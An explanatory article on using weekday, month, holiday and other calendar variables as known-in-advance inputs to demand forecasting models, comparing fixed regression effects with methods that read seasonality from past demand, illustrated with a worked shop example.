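# Calendar inputs in demand forecasting: weekday, month and holiday variables known in advance

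## What calendar inputs are and why their future values are known

Demand forecasting means estimating how much of something people will buy or use in a coming period. Shops use these estimates to order stock, call centres to set rosters and grid operators to schedule power plants. Most forecasts start from past demand, and many add calendar inputs because people shop, phone and switch on their heating in patterns that follow the week and the year. A calendar input is a variable that the forecaster computes from the date alone, such as the weekday, the month or a flag that marks public holidays. The forecaster can therefore work out its future values in advance. For example, 25 December 2026 is a Friday and, in many countries, a public holiday, although a shop won't know its sales for that day until the day is over.

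### The task and its data

Suppose a shop sells 100 units a day from Monday to Thursday, 120 on Friday, 150 on Saturday, 80 on Sunday and 20 on a public holiday. Its records start on 1 January 2025. At close on Sunday 6 December 2026, the manager wants a sales forecast for each of the next 28 days, from Monday 7 December to Sunday 3 January. The target is the quantity she forecasts, units per day. The forecast origin is the moment she makes the forecast, and the horizon is the 28 days ahead. She may use only what she knows at the origin. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a forecasting model trained in advance on many unrelated series, calls the origin the information cutoff.

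Her data fit in one table, of which these are six rows:

| Date | Weekday | Month | Public holiday | Units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Friday | 12 | 0 | 120 |
| 6 December 2026 | Sunday | 12 | 0 | 80 |
| 7 December 2026 | Monday | 12 | 0 | |
| 18 December 2026 | Friday | 12 | 0 | |
| 25 December 2026 | Friday | 12 | 1 | |
| 1 January 2027 | Friday | 1 | 1 | |

The full table has 705 rows with a sales figure and 28 without. A forecasting model uses the 705 rows to estimate how sales vary with the other columns, then predicts the 28 missing figures. It can do this because the calendar columns are filled in for every row. A regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, usually represents the weekday as seven 0/1 columns (one-hot encoding) and can model a smooth yearly curve with pairs of sine and cosine columns (Fourier terms). All of these columns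 depend only on the date.

The holiday column is the simplest and most widely used way to represent holidays in practice, according to Xu (2026), in *Modeling Holiday Effect on Retail Demand Forecasting*, a review of 42 studies. Xu also describes columns that count the days to the next holiday, which are known in advance too. On 18 December, for example, Christmas is seven days away. Zimmermann and Ziel (2025), in *Spatial Meteorological, Socio-Economic, and Political Risks in Probabilistic Electricity Demand Forecasting*, forecast hourly demand in 24 European countries up to a year ahead, using a holiday list that already ran to 2030. Because electricity use is lower throughout the Christmas season, they also marked every day from 18 December to 6 January as a winter holiday period.

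This certainty applies only to a day's label, such as "Friday" or "holiday". Whether next Friday will again bring 120 sales depends on customers keeping their habits. Even the label can change, because governments occasionally add or move a holiday at short notice.

### Known in advance, seen afterwards, or forecast

Forecasters call any input other than the target's own past a covariate. Suppose the manager adds three more columns for planned promotions, footfall (the number of people who come in) and the day's temperature. She can fill in all three for past dates. For 18 December, which is still in the future, she knows the planned promotions but not the footfall or the temperature.

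The manager has already planned a promotion for 18 December, so she enters a 1 in the promotion column for that date. Promotions that the shop has fixed are known-future covariates, like the weekday. *DeepAR* (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017), which describes an early neural network trained on many demand series at once, explicitly allows a price or promotion column only if its values also exist for the period to be forecast. The promotion column therefore helps only as far ahead as the shop plans. If the manager settles promotions two weeks in advance, the column is complete up to 20 December and blank after that, whereas the weekday column can be filled in for any future date.

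Footfall probably explains sales better than any other column in the table, but on 6 December its value for 18 December is unknown, just like that day's sales. Filling it in would require forecasting the number of visitors, which is hardly easier than forecasting sales. Footfall is therefore a past-only covariate, meaning the model can use its values only up to the forecast origin. Those values can still help, for instance if a rise in visitors during early December suggests a strong month.

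The manager cannot know the temperature of 18 December in advance, but she can enter a forecast of it. *LightGTS-Cov* (2026), a model that combines past demand with covariates, counts weather forecasts and plans announced beforehand among its "future-known" inputs, and readings from on-site sensors among the past ones. That is fair if the weather column holds forecasts issued no later than the forecast origin. Old forecasts are hard to find, though, and it is easy to use measured temperatures in their place. Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen warn in *Causal models and predictors*, a chapter of their open textbook on demand forecasting, that testing a method with the actual weather makes it look better than it will be in use. They advise forecasters to look first for inputs whose values they know in advance. They add that temperature and ice-cream sales share a yearly rhythm, so a model that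 already includes the season may gain little from the weather.

Hyndman and Athanasopoulos distinguish two kinds of forecast in the textbook chapter *Forecasting with regression*. An ex-ante forecast uses only what the forecaster knew when making it, while an ex-post forecast uses the values that the inputs later took. With temperature as an input, the two differ because the forecaster did not know the future weather. With calendar inputs they are the same, so any error comes from the model or from chance, not the inputs. Zimmermann and Ziel sort the influences on electricity demand in a similar way and class only calendar effects as deterministic. Weather, economic and political conditions, and the short-run drift of demand itself are all uncertain.

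Software for forecasting now builds these roles in. The library Darts, in the account of *Unified Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting* (2026), takes "past covariates" that end where the forecast starts and "future covariates" that run to where it ends. Meyer and colleagues write the forecast as a function of three blocks of data:

forecast for T+1 … T+H = f(target up to T, past covariates up to T, known-future covariates up to T+H)

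Here T is the last observed period and H the length of the horizon. Keeping the blocks apart in a neural network takes some care. In *Timestral* (2026), another pretrained model, the known-future covariates exchange information only with one another. If the weekday column could take in sales figures as well as information from earlier and later rows, it might carry a later sales figure back to an earlier row during training, and the model would learn to rely on information that isn't available when it forecasts.

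Known-future covariates also seem to improve forecasts more than past-only covariates do. Meyer and colleagues ran the same model with and without covariates on *fev-bench*, a collection of 100 forecasting tasks by Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025). Covariates raised the model's skill score, which measures the reduction in error relative to a simple benchmark, by 6.3 points on the 30 tasks that supply known-future covariates and by 2.7 points on tasks with only past covariates. The comparison is only suggestive because the two groups consist of different tasks and the covariates include more than calendar variables.

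### How a weekday column reaches dates that nobody has observed

Seasonality is a pattern that repeats over a fixed cycle. The shop has weekly seasonality, with its peak on Saturday, and would also have yearly seasonality if it sold more every December. Booms and recessions recur too, but at intervals nobody knows beforehand, so forecasters call them cyclical rather than seasonal, as *Time series components* in the Kolassa textbook explains. Easter moves between March and April, but the same chapter counts it as seasonal because its date is predictable.

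Every date occurs only once, so a column of raw dates would be useless for forecasting sales on Friday 18 December 2026. The weekday column replaces each date with one of seven labels, and by 6 December the shop's records include 101 Fridays. The model needs to estimate only one number for the Friday label, about 120, and can apply it to every later Friday, however far ahead. The holiday flag likewise lets the model forecast 25 December from other public holidays, when sales were 20, even though the records include no Christmas Day on a Friday (in 2025 it was a Thursday).

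Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues (2026), in *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, average past hourly demand over all hours with the same weekday and time of day, then assign that average to future hours with the same labels. They assume that every combination in the horizon occurs at least once in the past data. The assumption fails for the month column of a shop that opened in March 2026, because the last three rows of the horizon are labelled "January" and the shop has no January on record.

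The main alternative to a calendar column is a lag, a past value of the target used as an input. Sales seven days earlier capture the weekly pattern just as well, but they are known only for forecasts up to a week ahead. For Monday 7 December the lag is the figure for 30 November, which the manager has. For Monday 14 December it is the figure for 7 December, which she does not have yet. She must then either use older sales or feed the model's own forecasts back in as inputs. Salinas and colleagues use the model's forecasts. Their network samples a value from its forecast for one period and uses it as an input for the next.

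A lag can also miss the seasonal pattern when the model uses only a short window of past data. *KITE* (2026), a method for forecasting events, supplies a clock that gives the future position in the daily cycle, because the observed window may not cover a whole day. Unlike calendar inputs, however, lagged sales reflect changes such as a new competitor next door taking a quarter of the customers.

### Training period, test period and benchmark

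To find out whether the calendar columns help, the manager has to test them on days whose sales she already knows. She estimates the model on a training period, say up to 8 November 2026, then forecasts a 28-day test period, from 9 November to 6 December, and compares the forecasts with actual sales. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos point out in *Evaluating forecast accuracy* that errors on the training period are a poor guide, because the model has already been fitted to those data.

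One test period is a small sample, and this one contains neither Christmas nor New Year. Forecasters therefore move the origin forward step by step and repeat the test, which is called rolling-origin evaluation. In *Causal models and predictors*, Kolassa and co-authors fit a model to monthly sales from January 2005 to August 2020 and forecast September. They add September to the data, fit again and forecast October, and so on for twelve months. Shchur and colleagues use up to 20 origins for their smaller datasets.

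The usual benchmark for forecast errors is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the latest value from the same point in the cycle, so next Wednesday gets last Wednesday's sales. A forecast made this way on 6 December predicts 120 units for every Friday in the horizon, which is right for the 11th and the 18th but 100 units too high for 25 December and 1 January. The manager could instead repeat sales from the same date in the previous year. That gets Christmas Day right, but predicts only 100 units for Friday 18 December, because that date fell on a Thursday the year before. *Low-hanging fruit*, the Kolassa textbook's chapter on simple methods, recommends using the seasonal cycle that affects demand more, which for this shop is the weekly one.

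The mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, turns the comparison into one number. With daily data and a weekly season:

scale = average of |sales on a day − sales seven days earlier| over the training period

MASE = average of |sales − forecast| over the test period ÷ scale

Suppose the shop's sales vary around their pattern, and in the training period a day's sales differed from those of the same weekday a week earlier by 10 units on average. The scale is then 10. Over the 28 days from 7 December, the seasonal naive forecast should miss by about 10 units on each of the 26 ordinary days and by about 100 on each of the two holidays. Its average error is (26 × 10 + 2 × 100) / 28 = 16.4, and its MASE is 16.4 / 10 = 1.64.

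A forecast that uses long-run weekday averages and a holiday flag also does better on ordinary days than one that copies an earlier day, because its error includes the scatter of the new day but not that of the old one. If the scatter is independent from day to day, the average error falls to 10/√2, about 7.1, and the MASE to 0.71. Without the holiday flag, the same weekday averages have a MASE of 1.37, almost twice as high, because of errors on two of the 28 days.

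Across the nine real hourly datasets of Kreusel and colleagues, the seasonal naive forecast also does much worse on holidays, with a MASE of 2.94 compared with 0.97 on ordinary days.

A MASE score depends on the benchmark forecast used to scale it. Hyndman and Koehler, who introduced the measure in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006), divided by the error of a naive forecast, which repeats the previous value. In the shop, the weekly pattern alone makes neighbouring days differ by 20 units on average, so dividing by that error would cut every score above by half or more. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) argues for using the error of a seasonal naive forecast when the data are seasonal, and both Shchur and colleagues and Kreusel and colleagues do so.

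MASE still has two weaknesses. If the shop's sales followed the pattern exactly and its records included no holidays, the scale would be zero and the MASE undefined. And for a product that sells one unit a fortnight, the forecast with the lowest absolute error is always zero, as the Kolassa textbook shows in *Error measures*, so a forecast with a good MASE on slow sellers may be useless for ordering stock.

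Forecasters disagree about how to use calendar inputs. Some estimate a fixed effect for each weekday, month and holiday in a regression, because the date explains much of the regular variation in demand. Others use only past demand, because they think last week's and last year's sales already reflect the seasonal pattern and any changes in it. Still others include calendar inputs in one flexible model trained on many series, which learns which dates matter for which products.

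## The case for fixed calendar effects in a regression

Forecasters who favour fixed calendar effects point out that people's routines change slowly. If a shop has sold about 20 units more on Fridays than on Mondays for two years, it will probably do so next month. A regression expresses that difference as a number that the manager can read and question. The number works as well for a Friday in 2029 as for next Friday. Ziel and Steinert (2018), in *Probabilistic Mid- and Long-Term Electricity Price Forecasting*, reviewed research from 2011 to 2017 on forecasting electricity prices months or years ahead. Calendar inputs were among the most popular, largely because their future values are certain. Some researchers even left out inputs that track prices closely, because those inputs are hard to predict.

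### One weight for each weekday

For the shop, the regression looks like this:

sales = b0 + b1·Tue + b2·Wed + b3·Thu + b4·Fri + b5·Sat + b6·Sun + b7·Holiday + error

Each weekday stands for that day's 0/1 column, which statisticians call a dummy variable. Monday has no column, so on an ordinary Monday all the columns are 0 and the forecast is the intercept, b0. Every other weight measures a difference from Monday. Least squares, the usual method, picks the weights that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

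For the shop, the intercept is 100. Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday have a weight of 0, Friday +20, Saturday +50 and Sunday −20. Suppose the holiday weight is −100. The forecasts for two of the Fridays in the horizon are then:

18 December: 100 + 20 = 120

25 December: 100 + 20 − 100 = 20

A holiday weight of −100 lowers the forecast for an ordinary Friday from 120 to 20, which is right for Christmas Day and New Year's Day because both fall on a Friday this time. But the shop sells 20 on any holiday, and the same weight would give forecasts of 0 units for a Monday holiday, 50 for a Saturday and −20 for a Sunday. Because past holidays fell on several weekdays, least squares would actually fit a weight between −60 and −130, and the forecasts would be wrong for most of them. The manager can avoid this by treating a holiday as an eighth kind of day, with all the weekday columns set to 0. The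 weight is then −80, and every holiday forecast is 100 − 80 = 20.

*Some useful predictors*, a section of the Hyndman and Athanasopoulos textbook, models Australian quarterly beer production since 1992 with a straight-line trend and three quarterly dummies. Production is 34.7 megalitres lower in the second quarter than in the first, 17.8 lower in the third and 72.8 higher in the fourth. Each estimate has a standard error of about 4, and the model accounts for 92% of the variation. A brewer could check these numbers against experience, which is much harder with the thousands of weights in a neural network.

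Gaining that clarity can mean losing some accuracy. *Forecasting residential gas demand* (Fabbiani, Marziali and De Nicolao, 2020) compares five models, including a linear regression, for forecasting Italian household gas use one day ahead. The inputs were past demand, temperature forecasts, six weekday dummies, and flags for holidays, the first working day after a holiday and single working days between days off. A neural network had the lowest squared error. A Gaussian process, which forecasts from the most similar past days, came a close second and had the lowest absolute error.

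### Why seven weekday columns are one too many

Beginners often add a Monday column as well, and the regression then fails. Every date is exactly one weekday, so the seven columns add up to 1 in every row. The intercept is also a column of 1s. The model therefore contains the same information twice, and any amount can move from the intercept to the weekday weights without changing a single forecast:

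| | Intercept | Mon–Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 100 | 0 | 20 | 50 | −20 |
| Second set | 0 | 100 | 120 | 150 | 80 |
| Third set | 1,000 | −900 | −880 | −850 | −920 |

All three sets of coefficients give a forecast of 120 for an ordinary Friday. They fit the data equally well, so least squares has no unique solution. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos call this the dummy variable trap, and they advise using one column fewer than there are categories, which means six for weekdays, eleven for months and three for quarters.

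The forecasts are the same whichever category the manager leaves out. With Sunday as the base, the intercept is 80 and Friday's weight is +40, which again gives 120. She can also drop the intercept and keep all seven weekday columns, but this works for only one set of categories. If she then adds all twelve month columns, they also add up to 1 in every row and the problem returns.

Official statisticians often prefer a version without a base category. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *X-13ARIMA-SEATS Reference Manual* (2017), the January column is 1 in January, −1 in December and 0 in other months, and the columns for February to November follow the same pattern. Each weight measures the difference from an average month, and December's effect is minus the sum of the other eleven. Methods that shrink the weights towards zero can use all seven weekday columns, because among sets of weights that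 give the same predictions, they select the smallest.

### A smooth curve for the year

Eleven month dummies can represent yearly seasonality, but they give every day in a month the same effect. Suppose demand follows a smooth wave over the year, 30 units above average on 1 January and 30 below in early July. The average effect is +28.7 in January and +21.4 in February, so the forecast from a model with month dummies drops by about 7 units from 31 January to 1 February, while the wave falls by only a quarter of a unit. The forecast is 2.6 units too high on 31 January and 4.4 too low the next day.

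Fourier terms avoid the step. Joseph Fourier showed in 1807, as *Harmonic predictors and multiple seasonality* recounts, that a sum of sine and cosine waves can approximate any repeating pattern. For daily data the sum is:

yearly effect on day t = Σ (k = 1 to K) [ a_k · sin(2πkt / 365.25) + b_k · cos(2πkt / 365.25) ]

The first sine and cosine pair completes one wave a year, the second completes two, and so on up to K pairs. The regression estimates the weights a_k and b_k along with its other weights. One pair can place a single peak anywhere in the year, and more pairs let the seasonal curve turn more sharply.

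With monthly data, three sine-cosine pairs need six columns and month dummies need eleven, so the difference is small. It grows with the number of periods in the cycle. Dummies for the yearly pattern would take 51 columns with weekly data and 364 with daily data. Six pairs on monthly data give exactly the same forecasts as eleven month dummies, and they also use eleven columns because the sixth sine is zero in every month.

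Choosing K means trading detail against the risk of fitting noise. A common method is to fit the model with several values of K and keep the one with the lowest AICc, a score that rewards a close fit and adds a penalty for each parameter:

AICc = −2 · log(likelihood) + 2p + 2p(p + 1) / (n − p − 1)

In the *Dynamic harmonic regression* section of their OTexts textbook, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos try one to six sine-cosine pairs on monthly Australian spending in cafes, restaurants and takeaways from 2004 to 2016. The AICc drops markedly from four pairs to five, where it is lowest. Five pairs use ten columns, only one fewer than month dummies. The model presumably needs this many because spending changes too abruptly from month to month for a few smooth waves to capture.

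Sharp peaks are the main weakness of Fourier terms. If a shop's sales double in the week before Christmas and fall sharply afterwards, three pairs of Fourier terms will spread the peak into November and January. Forecasters who use a smooth yearly curve therefore add separate columns for Christmas. Month dummies are better than Fourier terms when demand changes on the first of the month, for example because a subsidy starts that day.

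### Monthly totals, extra Saturdays and Easter

Many companies forecast monthly totals. A monthly row has no weekday, but the weekday pattern still affects its total. Ignoring chance variation, the shop sells 750 units in an ordinary week. March 2025 had five Saturdays, Sundays and Mondays, so its total was 4 × 750 + 150 + 80 + 100 = 3,330 units. March 2026 had five Sundays, Mondays and Tuesdays, so its total was 3,280, which is 50 units lower even though customers' buying habits were the same.

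Statistical offices have long dealt with this problem because they publish seasonally adjusted monthly figures, which have the normal seasonal pattern removed. Young noted in *Estimating Trading-Day Variation in Monthly Economic Time Series*, a 1965 Census Bureau paper, that shops sell more on Fridays and Saturdays, so retail sales are higher in months with five Fridays or Saturdays.

Bell and Hillmer turned this into a regression in 1983. The obvious approach is to use seven columns that count the Mondays, Tuesdays and so on in each month. But the seven counts add up to the length of the month, which is much the same every year, so they overlap with the seasonal pattern. Bell and Hillmer separated the two parts, as Bell and Martin explain in *Modeling Time-Varying Trading-Day Effects in Monthly Time Series*:

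monthly total = a · (days in month) + Σ (i = Monday to Saturday) β_i · (number of day i − number of Sundays)

Here a is the average sales per day, and β_i is the difference between day i and that average. Sunday's difference is minus the sum of the other six. The shop's average day is 750/7 = 107.14 units, so β is −7.14 for Monday to Thursday, +12.86 for Friday and +42.86 for Saturday. In March 2026, Monday and Tuesday occurred as often as Sunday, and the other four days each occurred one time fewer, so the trading-day effect is 7.14 + 7.14 − 12.86 − 42.86, or about −41 units. Adding it to 31 × 107.14 = 3,321 gives 3,280, as before.

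If the model already has month columns, they account for the length of every month except February. The Census Bureau's program then adds a leap-year column, which is 0.75 in a leap-year February and −0.25 in other Februaries. It also offers a one-column version of the trading-day effect, equal to the number of weekdays minus 5/2 times the number of weekend days. That version treats Saturday and Sunday alike, so it would suit an office supplier better than this shop, where Saturday sales are almost twice Sunday's.

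Easter needs its own column because it can fall anywhere between 22 March and 25 April. The program assumes that demand changes some number of days w before Easter and stays at the new level until the day before it. The Easter column for a month is:

E = (number of the w days before Easter that fall in the month) / w

*Predefined specifications*, a guide to seasonal-adjustment settings, gives w = 8 as the default for X-13ARIMA-SEATS. Easter Sunday was on 5 April in 2026, so the eight days before it ran from 28 March to 4 April and the column is 0.5 in both months. In 2027 Easter falls on 28 March, so the column is 1 in March and 0 in April. If the shop sells 200 extra units before Easter each year, the model puts 100 in each month in 2026 and all 200 in March in 2027. The program also subtracts each month's average for 1600 to 2099 from the column, so that the Easter effect does not repeat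 what the March and April columns already contain.

Leaving out holidays that change date from year to year often makes forecasts worse, according to *Modeling and Model Selection for Moving Holidays*, a Census Bureau paper that mentions Chinese New Year, Passover and Ramadan. Christmas needs no column in monthly data because it always falls in December, so its effect can't be separated from the December effect. *Long, multiple and non-periodic seasonal cycles*, a chapter of the Kolassa textbook, describes paydays as another irregular case. If employers pay monthly, the gap between paydays varies from 28 to 31 days, which matches neither a weekly nor a fixed yearly cycle.

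The U.S. Census Bureau built these columns into its software in stages. *New Capabilities and Methods of the X-12-ARIMA Seasonal-Adjustment Program* (Findley, Monsell and colleagues, 1998) describes a version that included many regression tools and let users add their own columns. The Bureau released the successor, X-13ARIMA-SEATS, in July 2012 after working with the Bank of Spain.

### Errors that last longer than a day

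An ordinary regression treats each day's error as independent of the previous day's. In demand data the errors are rarely independent, since a cold spell or a rival's sale can affect a whole week. The Census Bureau's manual warns that ignoring this dependence typically leads to "grossly invalid results". For instance, three weeks of high demand in a row may look like strong evidence for a December effect when they have a single cause.

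The remedy is to keep the calendar columns and let the errors follow a time-series model of their own. In the simplest case, each error is a fraction of the previous one plus a new random part:

sales on day t = calendar effects on day t + z_t, where z_t = φ · z_{t−1} + new error

Suppose the shop sold 90 units on Sunday 6 December, 10 more than the calendar effects predict, and φ is 0.5. The forecast is then 100 + 5 = 105 for Monday and 102.5 for Tuesday. By the following Sunday the correction has shrunk to less than 0.1 units, and the forecast for 18 December is 120 with or without the correction. Recent sales improve the forecast for the first few days, and after that it depends almost entirely on the calendar effects.

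X-13ARIMA-SEATS uses a richer family of error models called ARIMA. It holds the error model fixed while estimating the regression weights, then holds the weights fixed while fitting the error model to the residuals, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos recommend the same structure, with Fourier terms as the regression part, for data with long seasonal cycles. Seasonal ARIMA and exponential smoothing, which estimate the seasonal pattern from past demand, were designed for short cycles, such as 12 monthly observations, and become hard to estimate when a cycle has 365 daily observations.

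Calendar columns can also conflict with the error model. Many seasonal models work with the change since the same month a year earlier. This removes fixed month effects, since January's effect minus itself is zero, so the manual rules out month dummies and Fourier terms in such models. Trading-day and Easter columns can still be used because their values differ from year to year. Bell and Martin therefore let the monthly pattern evolve in their models of American retail sales and used a regression only for Easter and the weekdays. The case for a fixed effect is thus stronger for some parts of the calendar than for others, even in official statistics.

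### Adding effects or multiplying them

So far every effect has been a number of units, the same at any level of sales. If the shop's business doubled, so that it sold 200 units on a Monday, an additive model would still add 20 for Friday and forecast 220. A forecaster who thinks of Friday as 20% busier than Monday would expect 240. To get that result, she fits the regression to the logarithm of sales, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers:

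log(sales) = log(100) + log(1.2) · Fri + log(1/6) · Holiday + …

For Christmas Day this gives 100 × 1.2 × 1/6 = 20, just as the additive model does. On other weekdays the multiplicative version comes much closer to the 20 units that the shop really sells on a holiday:

| Holiday falls on | Additive forecast | Multiplicative forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0 | 16.7 |
| Friday | 20 | 20 |
| Saturday | 50 | 25 |
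| Sunday | −20 | 13.3 |

Logarithms have drawbacks. A day with no sales has no logarithm, so the method fails for slow-selling products and for shops that close on holidays. Converting a forecast back from logarithms also usually gives the median of future sales, which is lower than the mean if sales have occasional high peaks. Seasonal-adjustment programs can run a statistical test to decide whether to use logarithms.

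### Prophet and additive models

Prophet, a free program that Facebook released in 2017, made this kind of model popular outside statistics departments. Taylor and Letham, who described it in *Forecasting at Scale* (2018), write demand as a sum:

demand(t) = trend(t) + seasonality(t) + holidays(t) + error

Prophet usually models the trend as a straight line that can bend at several dates. By default, it uses ten Fourier pairs for the yearly pattern and three for the weekly one. Three pairs make six columns, so on daily data the weekly part is equivalent to six weekday dummies. The user supplies a list of holidays with past and future dates, and each holiday gets its own weight, with optional extra columns for the days around it. Prophet pulls the seasonal and holiday weights towards zero, and users can choose to multiply the trend by these effects instead of adding them to it.

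Prophet gives each holiday one weight for all years, so it has the same weekday problem. The shop's only recorded Christmas Day was a Thursday, when sales were 80 below normal. Without shrinkage, the additive version would forecast 120 − 80 = 40 units for Friday 25 December 2026, twice the right figure. In the multiplicative version, Christmas Day cuts sales to a fifth of normal, and the forecast is 24. Prophet also lacks the autocorrelated errors described above, so a busy Sunday does little to raise Monday's forecast.

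*Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (Zimmermann and Ziel, 2024) uses a more elaborate model to forecast hourly demand up to a year ahead. Like a linear regression, a generalized additive model is a sum, but its terms are flexible curves instead of single weights. Each curve consists of short polynomial pieces, and a penalty discourages sharp bends unless the data support them. The model has separate curves for the hour of the day, week and year. It also has surfaces that combine the time of year with the hour of the day or week, so the evening peak, for example, can be higher in winter than in summer. The ends of each calendar curve meet, so the forecast does not jump at midnight on New Year's Eve.

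For holidays, Zimmermann and Ziel distinguish those with a fixed weekday, such as Good Friday, from those with a fixed date, such as 1 May. The effect of a fixed-date holiday depends on when it falls. On Sunday 1 May 2016, Germany used hardly less electricity than on any other Sunday. They therefore multiply the curve for such holidays by a factor between 0 and 1:

factor = (usual load at this hour of the week − usual Sunday load at this hour) / (usual midweek load at this hour − usual Sunday load at this hour)

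The factor is 0 on Sundays, close to 1 from Tuesday to Thursday, and in between on the other days. The holiday's effect runs from midday on the day before to midday on the day after.

Zimmermann and Ziel tested the model on data from 2015 to 2024. It was more accurate than ten common benchmark models and took only seconds to compute. In a quarter of the countries, its errors were in the range of those in grid operators' one-day-ahead forecasts. The model also uses temperature, the slowly changing level of demand and recent errors, so calendar inputs account for only part of its accuracy. However, accuracy fell when the researchers removed the holiday terms.

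### When the effects change over the years

Critics object that customers' habits change, and that a fixed weight then bases forecasts on old habits. Some of the clearest evidence comes from Bell and Martin, who studied monthly sales of American department stores, women's clothing shops and shoe shops from January 1967 to December 1998, a period in which many shops began to open on Sundays. In department stores the Sunday effect rose from below −2% to nearly zero.

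The Sunday effect of −2% is measured against a whole month's sales. An average day accounts for about 3.3% of a month, so Sunday sales were only about 40% of an average day's. By 1998 they were close to average, so a single weight for all 32 years would be badly wrong at both ends. The Friday and Tuesday effects in department stores also fell, while other weekdays changed less. In women's clothing shops the Sunday effect rose by little more than half a percentage point, and in shoe shops no weekday moved steadily in one direction. Drift can therefore be large, but it isn't universal, and it is usually slow compared with the two years of records the example shop has.

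Statisticians often respond by fitting the model to recent years only. Bell and Martin consider this crude, because the weights are still fixed within the shorter period. They prefer to let each weight move a little every month:

β this month = β last month + small random change

If the weights show no change over time, the estimated size of the changes is zero and the model is an ordinary regression. The forecast for a future month uses the latest value of the weight, so it can reach any horizon. The choice of base day makes no difference when the weights are fixed, but when six weights drift independently, the base day's weight has to offset all their changes and can move erratically. Bell and Martin found this in several series. Harvey's alternative treats all seven days alike but assumes that their weights drift at the same speed.

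In *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting*, Ziel (2021) handled changing demand by fitting his models to eight periods of different length, from the latest 28 days to the latest 1,123. Models fitted to short periods adapt quickly, while long periods contain enough data to estimate a yearly pattern. He then combined the forecasts, giving more weight to models that had recently done well. The method came third in a competition to forecast one city's electricity demand over 30 days in early 2021, and the differences between the top three were not statistically significant. He also tried neural networks and boosted decision trees, but they were less accurate and did not improve the combination. He suspects the main influences on demand are linear. His best models used past demand as well as the calendar, so the result supports simple regressions more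 than fixed calendar effects.

Hyndman and Athanasopoulos argue that seasonal patterns are usually "remarkably constant", so a fixed pattern is a disadvantage only in long series. This argument is more convincing for slow drift than for a sudden break. When the city in Ziel's data went into lockdown in March 2020, demand dropped and the weekly pattern changed abruptly. The public holiday on 11 December also had a smaller effect that year than before. Ziel allowed for this by scaling the holiday effect to the gap between busy and quiet hours in the previous week.

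Zimmermann and Ziel model the change as a change in the level of demand. They first fit the calendar and temperature curves, then average the remaining errors over the working hours of each week and smooth those averages into a slowly changing level. They then refit the model with that level included and forecast by carrying its latest value forward. In many countries this helped less during the first lockdowns, when the latest level predicted the following months poorly. Accuracy improved once they gave the model information about the lockdowns, which can't be computed from the calendar.

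## The case for reading seasonality from past demand alone

When a city goes into lockdown, as in Ziel's data, a regression fitted to three years of demand still forecasts mostly the old weekly pattern. A forecaster who copies last week's figures has the new pattern after seven days, because last Saturday's demand already reflects whatever has changed. The forecaster doesn't have to explain the change or add a variable for it.

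The approach also needs little upkeep. To use holiday variables, a chain with shops in twenty countries would need twenty holiday lists and someone to correct them whenever a government moves a holiday. Looking back seven rows in daily data requires no holiday list or even a weekday column. Several pretrained forecasting models also run on past values only. Simple methods are hard to beat. *Low-hanging fruit* cites a 2014 finding by Morlidge that, across several businesses, half of the forecasts were no better than repeating the last value.

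### Averaging and smoothing past weeks

No method can improve on the seasonal naive forecast if each Saturday's sales equal the previous Saturday's plus a random change. But if Saturday sales scatter around a steady 150, the forecaster copies last Saturday's luck as well. Averaging several weeks reduces the problem:

forecast for a Saturday = (sum of sales on the last k Saturdays) / k

If the scatter is independent from week to week with standard deviation σ, the forecast error has a standard deviation of σ·√(1 + 1/k). For the shop, where the seasonal naive forecast misses by 10 units on average, this gives:

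| Saturdays averaged | Average error if habits are steady | Weeks until a lasting change is fully in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 1 |
| 4 | 7.9 | 4 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 100 |

Averaging four weeks of sales removes most of the avoidable error. If Saturday sales rise permanently from 150 to 180, the four-week average gives forecasts of 157.5, 165, 172.5 and 180 over the next four Saturdays.

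A plain average gives the oldest of the four weeks the same weight as the latest. Exponential smoothing lets the weights fade gradually. C. C. Holt developed the basic method in 1957 and his student Peter Winters extended it in 1960, according to Goodwin, in *The Holt-Winters Approach to Exponential Smoothing*. The forecaster keeps running estimates of the level of sales (ℓ), the trend (b) and one seasonal value for each weekday (s), and updates them after every day's sales (y). With a weekly cycle, the equations in *Holt-Winters’ seasonal method*, another section of the Hyndman and Athanasopoulos textbook, become:

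forecast for day t+h = ℓ_t + h·b_t + latest s for that weekday

ℓ_t = α·(y_t − s_{t−7}) + (1 − α)·(ℓ_{t−1} + b_{t−1})

b_t = β·(ℓ_t − ℓ_{t−1}) + (1 − β)·b_{t−1}

s_t = γ·(y_t − ℓ_{t−1} − b_{t−1}) + (1 − γ)·s_{t−7}

The shop's level, its average daily sales, is 107.14, and Saturday's seasonal value is +42.86. Suppose sales have no trend, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.2. If the shop sells 170 units on a Saturday, 20 more than forecast, the level rises by 2 and Saturday's value by 4. The next Saturday's forecast is then 156, and the forecasts for all other days go up by 2. If γ is zero, the weekday pattern never changes, and the method amounts to a set of fixed weekday effects.

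Seasonal ARIMA, which Box and Jenkins made popular in 1970, works with differences between days. Its best-known version appears in Gu (2024), in *Seasonal Models*, for monthly data. With a seven-day cycle it is:

y_t = y_{t−7} + (y_{t−1} − y_{t−8}) + e_t − θ·e_{t−1} − Θ·e_{t−7} + θΘ·e_{t−8}

Here e is the error of each one-day-ahead forecast. The first term is the seasonal naive forecast. The bracket adds the amount by which yesterday's sales exceeded those of the same day a week earlier, and the θ and Θ terms subtract part of the recent forecast errors, since some of those errors were only chance. If the shop sold 100 units last Monday, then 90 on Sunday 6 December instead of the usual 80, and θ is 0.6, the forecast for Monday is 100 + 10 − 6 = 104.

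### What a weekday flag adds to a seven-day lag

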